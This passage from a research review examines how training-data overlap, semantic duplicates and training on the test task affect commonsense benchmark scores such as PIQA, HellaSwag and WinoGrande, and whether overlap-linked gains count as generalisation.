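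Two details of their method support this doubt. First, they searched for each question joined to its correct answer, without the wrong answers. A PIQA question was therefore more likely to be flagged if its correct solution consisted of common phrases. The Instance Popularity Score measures something similar with runs of seven tokens, and it is also associated with higher accuracy on PIQA. Second, the best threshold for PIQA with the Llama 1 models was only 13% of a question's tokens, so a single run of eight tokens passes it in any question of up to 61 tokens.

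Familiar phrases may thus account for most of the largest Llama 1 model's estimated gain of at least 10 points on PIQA. Meta's estimate of about 8 points for Llama 3 is uncertain for the same reason, since its method largely follows the same recommendations. Searching for the wrong answers as well would help to distinguish copied questions from familiar phrases, because a copy of a PIQA question would normally include both solutions, whereas ordinary instructions would usually include only the one that works.

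Choosing the threshold by the size of the gain also favours whichever division best separates easy questions from hard ones, even if the easy ones are easy for reasons other than contamination. On SocialIQA and COPA, even this procedure found no significant gain for any of the seven models, although it could mark up to about half of the questions as contaminated.

### Degrees of overlap in Winograd-style questions

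Emami and colleagues made an early attempt to grade overlap instead of sorting questions into just two groups. They used BM25, a standard formula for search engines, to rank the training sentences that contained both of a question's main verb phrases. For a sentence D and the search words q taken from a question, the score is

The formula is Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k + 1) / [f(q, D) + k × (1 − b + b × |D|/L)], where the sum is over the search words q.

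f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in the sentence D, |D| is the length of D, L is the average sentence length, and k and b are constants. IDF(q) is higher for words that occur in few sentences. A sentence therefore scores high if it is fairly short and shares many rare words with the question.

For the question "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", an exact copy scored 43.0. A sentence about a man who couldn't lift something "because it was so heavy" scored 36.1. One about a driver with a steel plate in his back and a heavy ramp scored 18.9.

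The table compares accuracy on questions with and without a match, for the original Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) and a similar test called DPR. The models had already been trained on other questions about pronouns, so these are not zero-shot scores. RoBERTa has more matches because it was trained on more text.

| Test | Model | With a match | Without a match | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
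| WSC | BERT | 79.2% of 53 | 69.5% of 220 | 9.7 |
| WSC | RoBERTa | 91.7% of 252 | 85.7% of 21 | 6.0 |
| DPR | BERT | 86.9% of 246 | 83.9% of 318 | 3.0 |
| DPR | RoBERTa | 94.1% of 306 | 91.8% of 258 | 2.3 |

As on WinoGrande, accuracy is higher on questions with a match. Emami and colleagues mark every difference as significant, but a standard test on the published counts gives p-values above 0.1. RoBERTa's 6-point difference on WSC depends on 21 questions without a match. It answered 18 of them correctly, and one more correct answer would have removed most of the difference. The differences all go in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the two models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. Emami and colleagues also point out that the matched questions may be easier for some other reason.

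#### Why exact copies did not help

On WSC, RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on questions with a BM25 score above 35 than on the rest. If memorised copies caused the effect, it should be largest for these questions, because they have the closest matches. Emami and colleagues found that many of these matches were exact copies of the test sentence, often from texts that discuss the challenge.

An exact copy of a test question does not contain the answer. "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" leaves open who was heavy, however often it appears in the training data. A looser match such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" is more useful, because "she" refers to Melissa, the person Tom could not lift.

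This result again rests on very few questions. Only 37 fell below the cut-off for RoBERTa, so 2.6 points is about one question. BERT did 28.9 points better on its closest matches, but there were only six. The explanation is convincing mainly because of how the sentences work, and the accuracy figures add little.

#### When the source contains the answer

The correct ending to a HellaSwag question is the text that actually followed in the WikiHow article or video caption. A corpus that contains the WikiHow article therefore contains the passage with its correct ending, but not necessarily any of the machine-written wrong endings. A model trained on that corpus could benefit even if nobody had ever published the benchmark. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this derivative contamination and note that keeping the test questions private does not prevent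 it.

*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, offers some evidence of such an effect. It splits HellaSwag by source. The models with the best overall scores tended to do much better on the WikiHow questions than on the video captions. The smallest Gaperon model scored below other models mostly because of the WikiHow questions. If those questions were just easier, they should have been easier for that model too. Training on WikiHow pages would explain the difference, but so would training on more how-to text of any kind.

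### Paraphrases and shallow generalisation

A training example can also pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such an example a semantic duplicate. It has the same logical structure as the test question, so a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question. They use the term shallow generalisation for cases where training on duplicates of some questions raises accuracy on the rest of the same test but not on related tests.

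N-gram searches miss most of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the data used to refine Olmo 3 after pretraining, and 1% of its pretraining data, for text close in meaning to the questions in two programming tests, MBPP (short Python programs) and CodeForces (competition problems). They then had a language model judge which matches were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the CodeForces questions. A search for runs of 13 words would have removed 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates. The 13-word search that found very few matches for PIQA and HellaSwag could therefore have missed many paraphrases of their questions.

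To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 further on copies or duplicates of half of a test's questions and then tested it on the other half. They did this with MBPP, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about a story). The table shows accuracy on the half left out of this training.

| Further training | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
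| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0% to 87.9% | 28.4% to 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar text without duplicates | 65.3% to 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on questions the model had not trained on, about as much as on questions it had trained on. Recalling training questions cannot explain the gain on the untrained ones. The model must have learned something about how MuSR questions work, or how to write out the reasoning they need, since the training answers came from a stronger model. ZebraLogic showed no such benefit from duplicates, but its results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of that test.

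The effect on MuSR persisted with fewer duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without duplicates. Four duplicates of a question per 10,000 examples matches the rate they estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data, although duplicates made up 5% of the mixture.

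#### Gains on related tests

Accuracy on the related tests mostly stayed the same, but two of the three comparisons were unlikely to show a gain. For MuSR, the related test was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to guessing. For ZebraLogic, it was ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions, not logic puzzles. The closest comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, another programming test. Training on semantic duplicates raised HumanEval accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain was not confined to MBPP. The case for shallow generalisation therefore depends mainly on MuSR and a weak comparison test.

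#### Text that is only similar

Training on the most similar non-duplicate text did not clearly improve results on any of the three tests. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough to raise scores. Kim and colleagues did raise scores by selecting suitable documents, but their models learned from 70 billion tokens of selected text, not a small set of additional examples.

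The null result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The "most similar" texts for MuSR were not very similar to its questions, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing closer. On MBPP, the scores were 48.8% with similar text and 53.6% with semantic duplicates, a difference of about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

In their training experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues used commonsense benchmarks (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande) only to check that further training had not damaged other abilities. They did not search for paraphrases of those questions. Their definition of a semantic duplicate would be hard to apply to PIQA. A web page that explains how to make a pillow from an inflated trash bag might count as a duplicate, because it contains all that a model needs to answer the pillow question, but it is also an ordinary source of the practical knowledge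 that PIQA is meant to test.

### What developers report

Outsiders can rarely run these searches because most developers do not publish their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, argue that anyone who publishes a score on a public test should also release the training data or report the overlap, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. Of the 30 developers they examined in 2024, four had released the training data for their main model and another five had published a method and results for measuring its overlap.

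Other safeguards are only partial substitutes. Private test sets require trust in whoever holds them, and new questions are no longer unseen once later models train on them. Some test authors add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can filter them out of training data, but copies elsewhere on the web may lack the string. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues also tried to persuade developers to adopt a common protocol. A few showed interest, but most had little incentive to take part.

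More recent reports are still incomplete. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 41 documents to see which of five kinds of contamination each one covered, including leaked questions, leaked source material and answers that a model looks up during the test. About half the documents came from AI developers and half from evaluation papers. No document covered all five kinds. The two checkers often disagreed about individual documents, so the audit's more detailed percentages are uncertain.

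Some developers publish their own analyses. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, describes a search for five-word sequences that gives more weight to rare ones, and a search by meaning in the data used after pretraining. It reports that removing contaminated examples made little difference to most scores.

One search flagged 55% of PIQA's questions and another flagged at most 0.12%, so a single contamination percentage would not be enough. Readers also need to know the length of the matching runs, the threshold, how much of the training data the developer searched, and whether the search included the wrong answers. If they also had the model's accuracy on the clean questions, they could work out the estimated gain.

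## Does a link with overlap show that a gain is not generalisation?

Near-verbatim copies of HellaSwag and PIQA questions seem to be rare in the open corpora, so few correct answers are likely to come from memorised questions. Many could still come from training text that merely resembles the test. Zhang and colleagues raise this doubt about adapted models when they ask whether such models can generalise or have "merely learned how to answer questions statistically". A link between accuracy and overlap seems to favour the less flattering answer, but the inference needs four premises:

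1. Accuracy is higher where overlap with the training data is higher.
2. Training on the overlapping text causes the difference. The questions with more overlap are not simply easier.
3. The training works through the form of the words and not through the knowledge they carry.
4. A gain of that kind is not generalisation.

Whether accuracy rises with overlap depends on the test and the measure. Accuracy rises with phrase popularity on PIQA but not on WinoGrande. It rises with Kim and colleagues' word-match measure on ten tests but not on a grammar test. It had no clear relationship with the 2022 vocabulary measure.

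### Easier questions or an effect of training

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, half in common words and half in rare words. Of the 500 questions in common words, 400 are easy, compared with 200 of the 500 in rare words. A model trained on some corpus answers 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly, whatever their wording. Its accuracy is therefore 84% on the questions in common words and 72% on those in rare words.

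Wording does not cause the 12-point difference in this example. The difference appears because the questions with common words tend to be easier. A weaker model that never trained on the corpus shows the same difference if it answers 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. Difficulty is a confounder here because it is related to both wording and accuracy.

| | Common words | Rare words | Difference in points |
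|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the corpus | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Trained on it, wording has no effect | 84% | 72% | 12 |
| Trained on it, 8 extra points on common words | 92% | 72% | 20 |

Subtracting the untrained model's difference from the trained model's gives an estimate of the effect of exposure. This estimate is 0 points if wording has no effect and 8 points in the last row. It assumes that, without exposure, training would have added the same number of points to both groups. If training instead corrected the same share of errors in each group, the easier group would gain less, as may have happened with answer similarity.

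In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found a real case in which overlap marked the type of question. They paired related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often both occur in the same document of the Pile. Where the count was around 150, small Pythia models answered fewer than 10% of the MMLU questions correctly. The researchers read those questions and found unusually many mathematics and reasoning problems. Difficulty can't fully explain the low score, since random guessing would get 25% right, but subject matter clearly varies with the phrase counts, so a plot of accuracy against those counts also reflects differences between subjects.

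#### Which designs rule this out

| Design | Example | Rules out easier questions? | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, questions with more or less overlap | Phrase popularity on PIQA | No | Subject and difficulty for people |
| Same questions before and after adaptation | Zhang and colleagues | Yes, apart from room for improvement | Practice at the task |
| Same test, different knowledge graphs | Ma and colleagues | Yes | Facts, phrasing and number of training questions |
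| Same test, different pretraining corpora | Kim and colleagues | Yes | Topic, genre and quality of the text |
| Selected or random documents from one corpus | Kim and colleagues | Yes | Topic and length of the documents |
| Original or reworded questions | Ruzzetti and colleagues | Yes, if the new wording is as clear | How natural the wording is |

Kim and colleagues call their comparison between corpora "associational" because the corpora also differ in genre and filtering. Selecting documents within one corpus removes some of those differences, so it is better evidence that the choice of training text changes the score.

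The popularity gap on PIQA is the largest of these effects, but it comes from the weakest design. Comparing Pythia with OLMo could control for difficulty without training a new model. The correct answer's advantage in phrase counts is larger in the Pile for some PIQA questions and larger in Dolma for others. If exposure matters, Pythia should do relatively well on the first group and OLMo on the second. Difficulty would not produce this pattern, because an easy question should be easy for both. Ruzzetti and colleagues have the popularity scores and the answers for both model families but do not report this comparison. The effect might be hard to detect, because both corpora contain a lot of web text and most phrases probably rank in a similar order in each.

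#### Tracing the effect of single documents

Wang and colleagues tried to get closer to causation by estimating how much individual documents helped. A training step on a document changes the model's parameters so that the document becomes more probable. If the same change also makes the answer to a test question more probable, the document helps with that question. The researchers measured this with gradients, which give the direction in which each parameter would have to move to reduce or increase an error. For a document d and a test question q,

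influence(d, q) = Σ gradient(d) · gradient(q),

where the sum runs over several saved versions of the model from different points in pretraining. A large positive value means that training on the document pushes the model towards the right answer.

They did this for translation, MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In all three, documents with both the question phrase and the answer phrase had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. Influence was greatest on TriviaQA.

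This result supports the premise that exposure has an effect of its own. However, it is based on 50 documents per test question and concerns only the probability of the right answer. On a multiple-choice test, the same documents might also raise the probability of a wrong option. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that the effect comes entirely from word forms. Documents with only the answer phrase also train the model on the answer's words, but they helped less than documents that connect those words to the question.

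### Words or the knowledge they carry

A thought experiment with three corpora shows what it would take to separate words from knowledge. Each corpus consists of the same general text plus an equal amount of material related to PIQA:

- The first adds the facts in other words. For the pillow question, it might contain "An inflated bin liner closed with elastic will do as a garden cushion".
- The second adds the words of real instructions in shuffled order, so that no fact survives: "Tie an outdoor rubber into trash blow and make with a pillow bag band".
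- The third adds the original instructions, which have both the facts and the words.

A developer trains one model on each, and a fourth on the general text with unrelated material added. Suppose the fourth model scores 60% on PIQA. These are some of the possible results for the others:

| Facts in other words | Shuffled words | Original instructions | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70% | The gain comes from word forms |
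| 70% | 60% | 70% | The gain comes from knowledge |
| 65% | 65% | 70% | Words and knowledge contribute equally |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | The model needs the facts in familiar wording |

The premise about word forms is fully correct only if shuffled words help as much as the original instructions. The case is harder to classify if the original instructions help but neither of the other additions does. The model would then need the facts, since the words alone don't help, but it could use them only when the test repeated the wording in which it learned them.

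Shuffling also destroys grammar, so a low score with shuffled words might be due to the lost grammar rather than missing facts. A better test would swap words between sentences so that each sentence stays grammatical but becomes false or useless, for example "Blow into a rubber pillow and tie with an outdoor bag".

#### Shuffled corpora

Nobody seems to have run this experiment for PIQA, but *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) trained RoBERTa models on shuffled text. It concludes, mostly from tests of general language understanding, that word order matters little in pretraining if a model can learn what it needs about order in later training. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) gave the same models harder tests, including WinoGrande and COPA, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

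| Pretraining text | WinoGrande | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Groups of four words shuffled within sentences | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Groups of two words shuffled within sentences | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Single words shuffled within sentences | 55.7% | 59.7% |
| Words shuffled across the whole corpus | 51.7% | 56.1% |

The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows. Shuffling a corpus doesn't change how often each word occurs, so unigram cross-entropy, which ignores word order, would be about the same for both. If word frequencies alone produced the accuracy, the two models would score about the same. On WinoGrande, the fully shuffled model is 11 points worse and barely better than guessing. On COPA, its advantage over guessing is about half the other model's, although that figure is uncertain because the test is small.

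Shuffling within sentences does much less damage, because a model can still learn which words occur together, such as "knife", "cut" and "bread". Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the shuffled text kept traces of the original order. Short sentences often kept some neighbouring words together by chance, and words made of several tokens stayed whole.

These results are only a rough substitute for the thought experiment. All the models were trained on questions from each test before being evaluated on it, so the scores are not zero-shot, and the models could have learned about word order from those questions. WinoGrande is also poorly suited to detecting an effect of word associations, because its creators removed the questions that such associations could solve. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that this filtering is one reason why shuffling hurts so much there.

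#### Facts in other words

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that a model trained further on a new fact can answer questions about what follows from it. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. The training sentence contains neither "language" nor "Japanese", so the model must have combined the new fact with something it already knew about Tokyo. Training text can therefore help a model by giving it relevant knowledge, even when the question and answer use different words.

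The comparison of document filters supports the same conclusion for commonsense tests, since the filter that selected documents with similar meaning raised accuracy more than another filter with the same word match.

But a model that can retrieve a fact in one question format cannot always retrieve it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows a model through pretraining and records when it can first retrieve a fact in each of several formats. Once the model could retrieve a fact in one format, the researchers checked whether it could do so in another by an expected point in training. It could in 72% of cases for multiple-choice questions, 50% for open questions and 32% for sentence completion. Lucky guesses may have raised the multiple-choice figure. Even so, much of what the model had learned was tied to a format. This is closer to the last row of the table of possible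 results than to a clean split between words and knowledge.

The wording of the instruction before a question also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite this instruction using phrases that were either common or rare in the pretraining data. On TriviaQA, all five models they tried did better with the common phrases, by between 0.3 and 19 points. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, all five did slightly worse with them, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. The questions and the models' knowledge were the same each time, so the TriviaQA gains must come from making that knowledge easier to use. However, the researchers compared only one instruction of each kind, and the one with rare phrases may also have been less clear.

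#### Longer phrases

Form and knowledge are fairly easy to separate for single words, but harder to separate for longer sequences. For example, any corpus in which "into a trash bag and tie with" is common also contains the information that people tie trash bags.

The strongest evidence for an effect of wording is the large association between phrase popularity and PIQA accuracy, but popular phrases also carry knowledge, so the association may not come from wording alone. Single-word frequencies carry little knowledge, and there is no good evidence that they account for much accuracy by themselves. The synonym test suggests that familiar wording does help, though odd replacement words may explain part of that result.

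### What counts as generalisation

Even if a gain came from familiar wording, it might still be generalisation. The traditional definition requires only that a model do well on test items it did not train on, drawn from the same source as its training items. Ruzzetti and colleagues object that this definition does not specify how similar the training and test items may be. They add that the definition is hard to apply when developers keep their training data secret, because outsiders can't tell which items are unseen.

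Other researchers set a higher standard, which requires success on related tests. Spiesberger and colleagues describe "shallow" gains that fail this standard, but still call them generalisation because the model did not train on the questions it answered. *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?* (2021) includes a version of this standard for knowledge graphs, under which a model that has learned from several graphs should need less effort to learn a new one. *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* instead uses 20 tasks at five levels of complexity to measure how much worse a model does on data unlike its training data than on data like it.

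A third standard, the one behind the synonym test, is success under rewording.

A gain can count as generalisation by one of these standards but not by another. Choosing documents by UCE raised accuracy on questions that were almost all absent from the corpus, which counts as generalisation by the traditional standard. But it hardly changed the average on other tests, and Kim and colleagues say that the gain should not count as generalisation to unseen targets. Adaptation with artificial questions does better on related tests, because every benchmark is a new test for the adapted model. By that standard, even RoBERTa's 2.5-point gain on WinoGrande is generalisation, though small, because WinoGrande shares neither a source nor a sentence form with the artificial questions.

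#### Generalisation as distance from the corpus

Wang and colleagues propose a definition that builds overlap in. For a phrase x in a question and a related phrase y in its answer, they estimate from the corpus how strongly x predicts y:

P(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x).

C(x, y) is the number of times the two phrases occur in the same document, and C(x) is the number of times x occurs. If "capital of France" occurs 1,000 times and "Paris" occurs with it 800 times, the estimate is 0.8. The researchers check whether a model gives higher probabilities to the pairs with higher estimates. They call the rank correlation between these probabilities and the estimates "distributional memorization", and treat generalisation as its opposite.

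On TriviaQA, the correlation Wang and colleagues found was above 0.35 by their best measure, and it grew with model size. On MMLU, it was weaker and fell as models got larger. In translation from six languages, quality rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the corpus, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that occur nowhere in the corpus. Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra data taught the models to translate and did not just give them translations to repeat.

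If they are right, translation is a direct counterexample to the inference from overlap, because quality is correlated with overlap even though the gain is generalisation. They make the general point that improved generalisation from more relevant data could also explain why accuracy rises with phrase counts. The translation result is not very strong evidence for this, though, because it compares six languages, with Hungarian at one end and French at the other, and French is also much closer to English.

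The definition counts a model as memorising if it is more confident that Paris is the capital of France than it is about obscure capitals, although a well-read person would show the same pattern. It also counts noise as generalisation, because a model with random probabilities would have a correlation near zero. This matters for GSM8K, where Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation and concluded that generalisation drives the improvement. The Pythia models in that comparison solve fewer than 5% of the problems, so there are few correct answers to explain.

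### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is more about whether a comparison is fair than whether a gain is genuine. The researchers distinguish training on the test data, which everyone rejects, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the test to prepare a model for it. Examples include putting multiple-choice questions in pretraining data and choosing pretraining data by how well models trained on it do on benchmarks. Adaptation with artificial questions and the selection of documents for PIQA both fit this description. The researchers say that the practice "is not a malpractice", but that it makes scores hard to compare when some models have had more of it than others.

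They tested 56 base models and compared those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices more often. They fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is then the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. The researchers next trained every model on the same set of practice questions and fitted the equation again.

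| Test and format | Newer models' advantage in points | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, options listed in the prompt | 7.3 | Not significant |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | Not significant |
| HellaSwag, each ending scored separately | Not significant | – |
| HellaSwag, options listed in the prompt | 11.4 | Not significant |

If overlap had let the newer models memorise HellaSwag, they should have done better in both formats. They did better only when they had to pick from a list, which suggests that they had become better at multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared when the program scored each answer separately.

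The practice questions seem unlikely to erase real differences in knowledge between models, because models with more pretraining still scored higher afterwards, and the relationship between scores and computing power became more regular. The researchers also checked the method by giving some of the older models extra practice. This gave those models an advantage like that of the newer models, and giving all of them equal practice removed it.

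In the 2022 study, RoBERTa-large's lead of almost 18 points over T5-3b on PIQA disappears once both models have trained on 1% of the artificial questions.

If success on related tests is the standard for generalisation, skill at multiple choice meets it. Practice questions for MMLU, which came from other benchmarks, also improved results on HellaSwag and a science test. But a model can gain this skill without learning anything more about the world. To show that knowledge has generalised, the related tests would have to differ in format as well as content.

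Researchers have since disagreed about the remedy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent this kind of training, and propose giving every model the same preparation. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban and which became normal for everyone. Spiesberger and colleagues, who regard their semantic duplicates as a related problem, want a strict separation of training and test data, checked on open training data, and say that nobody has yet tried it for language models. Equal preparation makes it possible to tell which of two models is better, but not how much of either model's score reflects common sense. A strict separation could help with that, but it would remove text from which a model might legitimately learn.

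### Likely statements as common sense

There is a good case against treating a sense of what people usually write as a poor substitute for knowledge, as the argument so far has done. Much of common sense is knowing what usually happens: people tie bags, knives cut, and someone who spills food will probably mop it up. People learn this from repeated experience, which for a language model means text. On this view, a model that does better where its training text is richer is behaving like any other learner, and it would be worrying if its accuracy were unrelated to its training text.

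The weakness of this view is that people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. "Black sheep" is a common phrase, although most sheep are white, and hardly anyone writes that tin cans do not inflate. A model that only tracked phrases would go wrong in such cases, so the useful questions for telling it apart from a model with common sense are those in which the wrong answer has the more familiar wording.

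Ruzzetti and colleagues do not report accuracy on the questions whose wrong answer is more popular, but their results imply a lower limit for a similar set. Their four models score between 74.0% and 79.2% on PIQA overall. If the gap between the high- and low-popularity halves is at most 20 percentage points, accuracy in the low-popularity half must be at least 64%. The correct answers in that half have the least favourable wording, and the models still do clearly better than guessing. If the wrong answer is the more popular one in most of these questions, the models must be using something besides phrase popularity. WinoGrande's paired sentences provide a similar check.

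It seems fair to count a sense of what is likely as part of common sense, but not as a replacement for the rest.

### When there is no correlation

Neither a link with overlap nor the lack of one shows whether a gain is generalisation. The 2022 study found no link with vocabulary overlap, but it could have missed a real effect for several reasons.

One is the number of questions. With 460 questions in each quartile and accuracy around 70%, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two quartiles is as follows:

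| True difference in accuracy | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 17% |
| 5 points | 38% |
| 10 points | 91% |

The comparison of RoBERTa's gains between halves is not much more precise. If a fifth of the answers changed, the 95% interval includes a benefit of up to 2.9 points from familiar tokens, about as large as the gains Kim and colleagues got by selecting documents.

A weak measure hides effects even in a large sample. If errors in the measure are random,

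observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the measure and real familiarity.

Suppose familiarity correlates at 0.15 with accuracy, and average reciprocal token frequency correlates at only 0.3 with familiarity. The observed correlation would be 0.045, which a study with all 1,838 questions would detect about half the time.

The measure pools right and wrong answers, which can hide even a strong preference for the more familiar answer, and a larger sample could not correct this.

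Zhang and colleagues also infer generalisation from low domain overlap, writing that gains on tests that do not share a source with the knowledge graphs signify "strong generalization". Even a large gain on those tests would not prove generalisation, because a test can have little in common with ConceptNet and ATOMIC and still resemble the training data in other ways. Both the artificial questions and PIQA ask a model to choose between short pieces of text, and the web pages RoBERTa was first trained on may contain plenty of advice on topics that PIQA covers, such as pillows.
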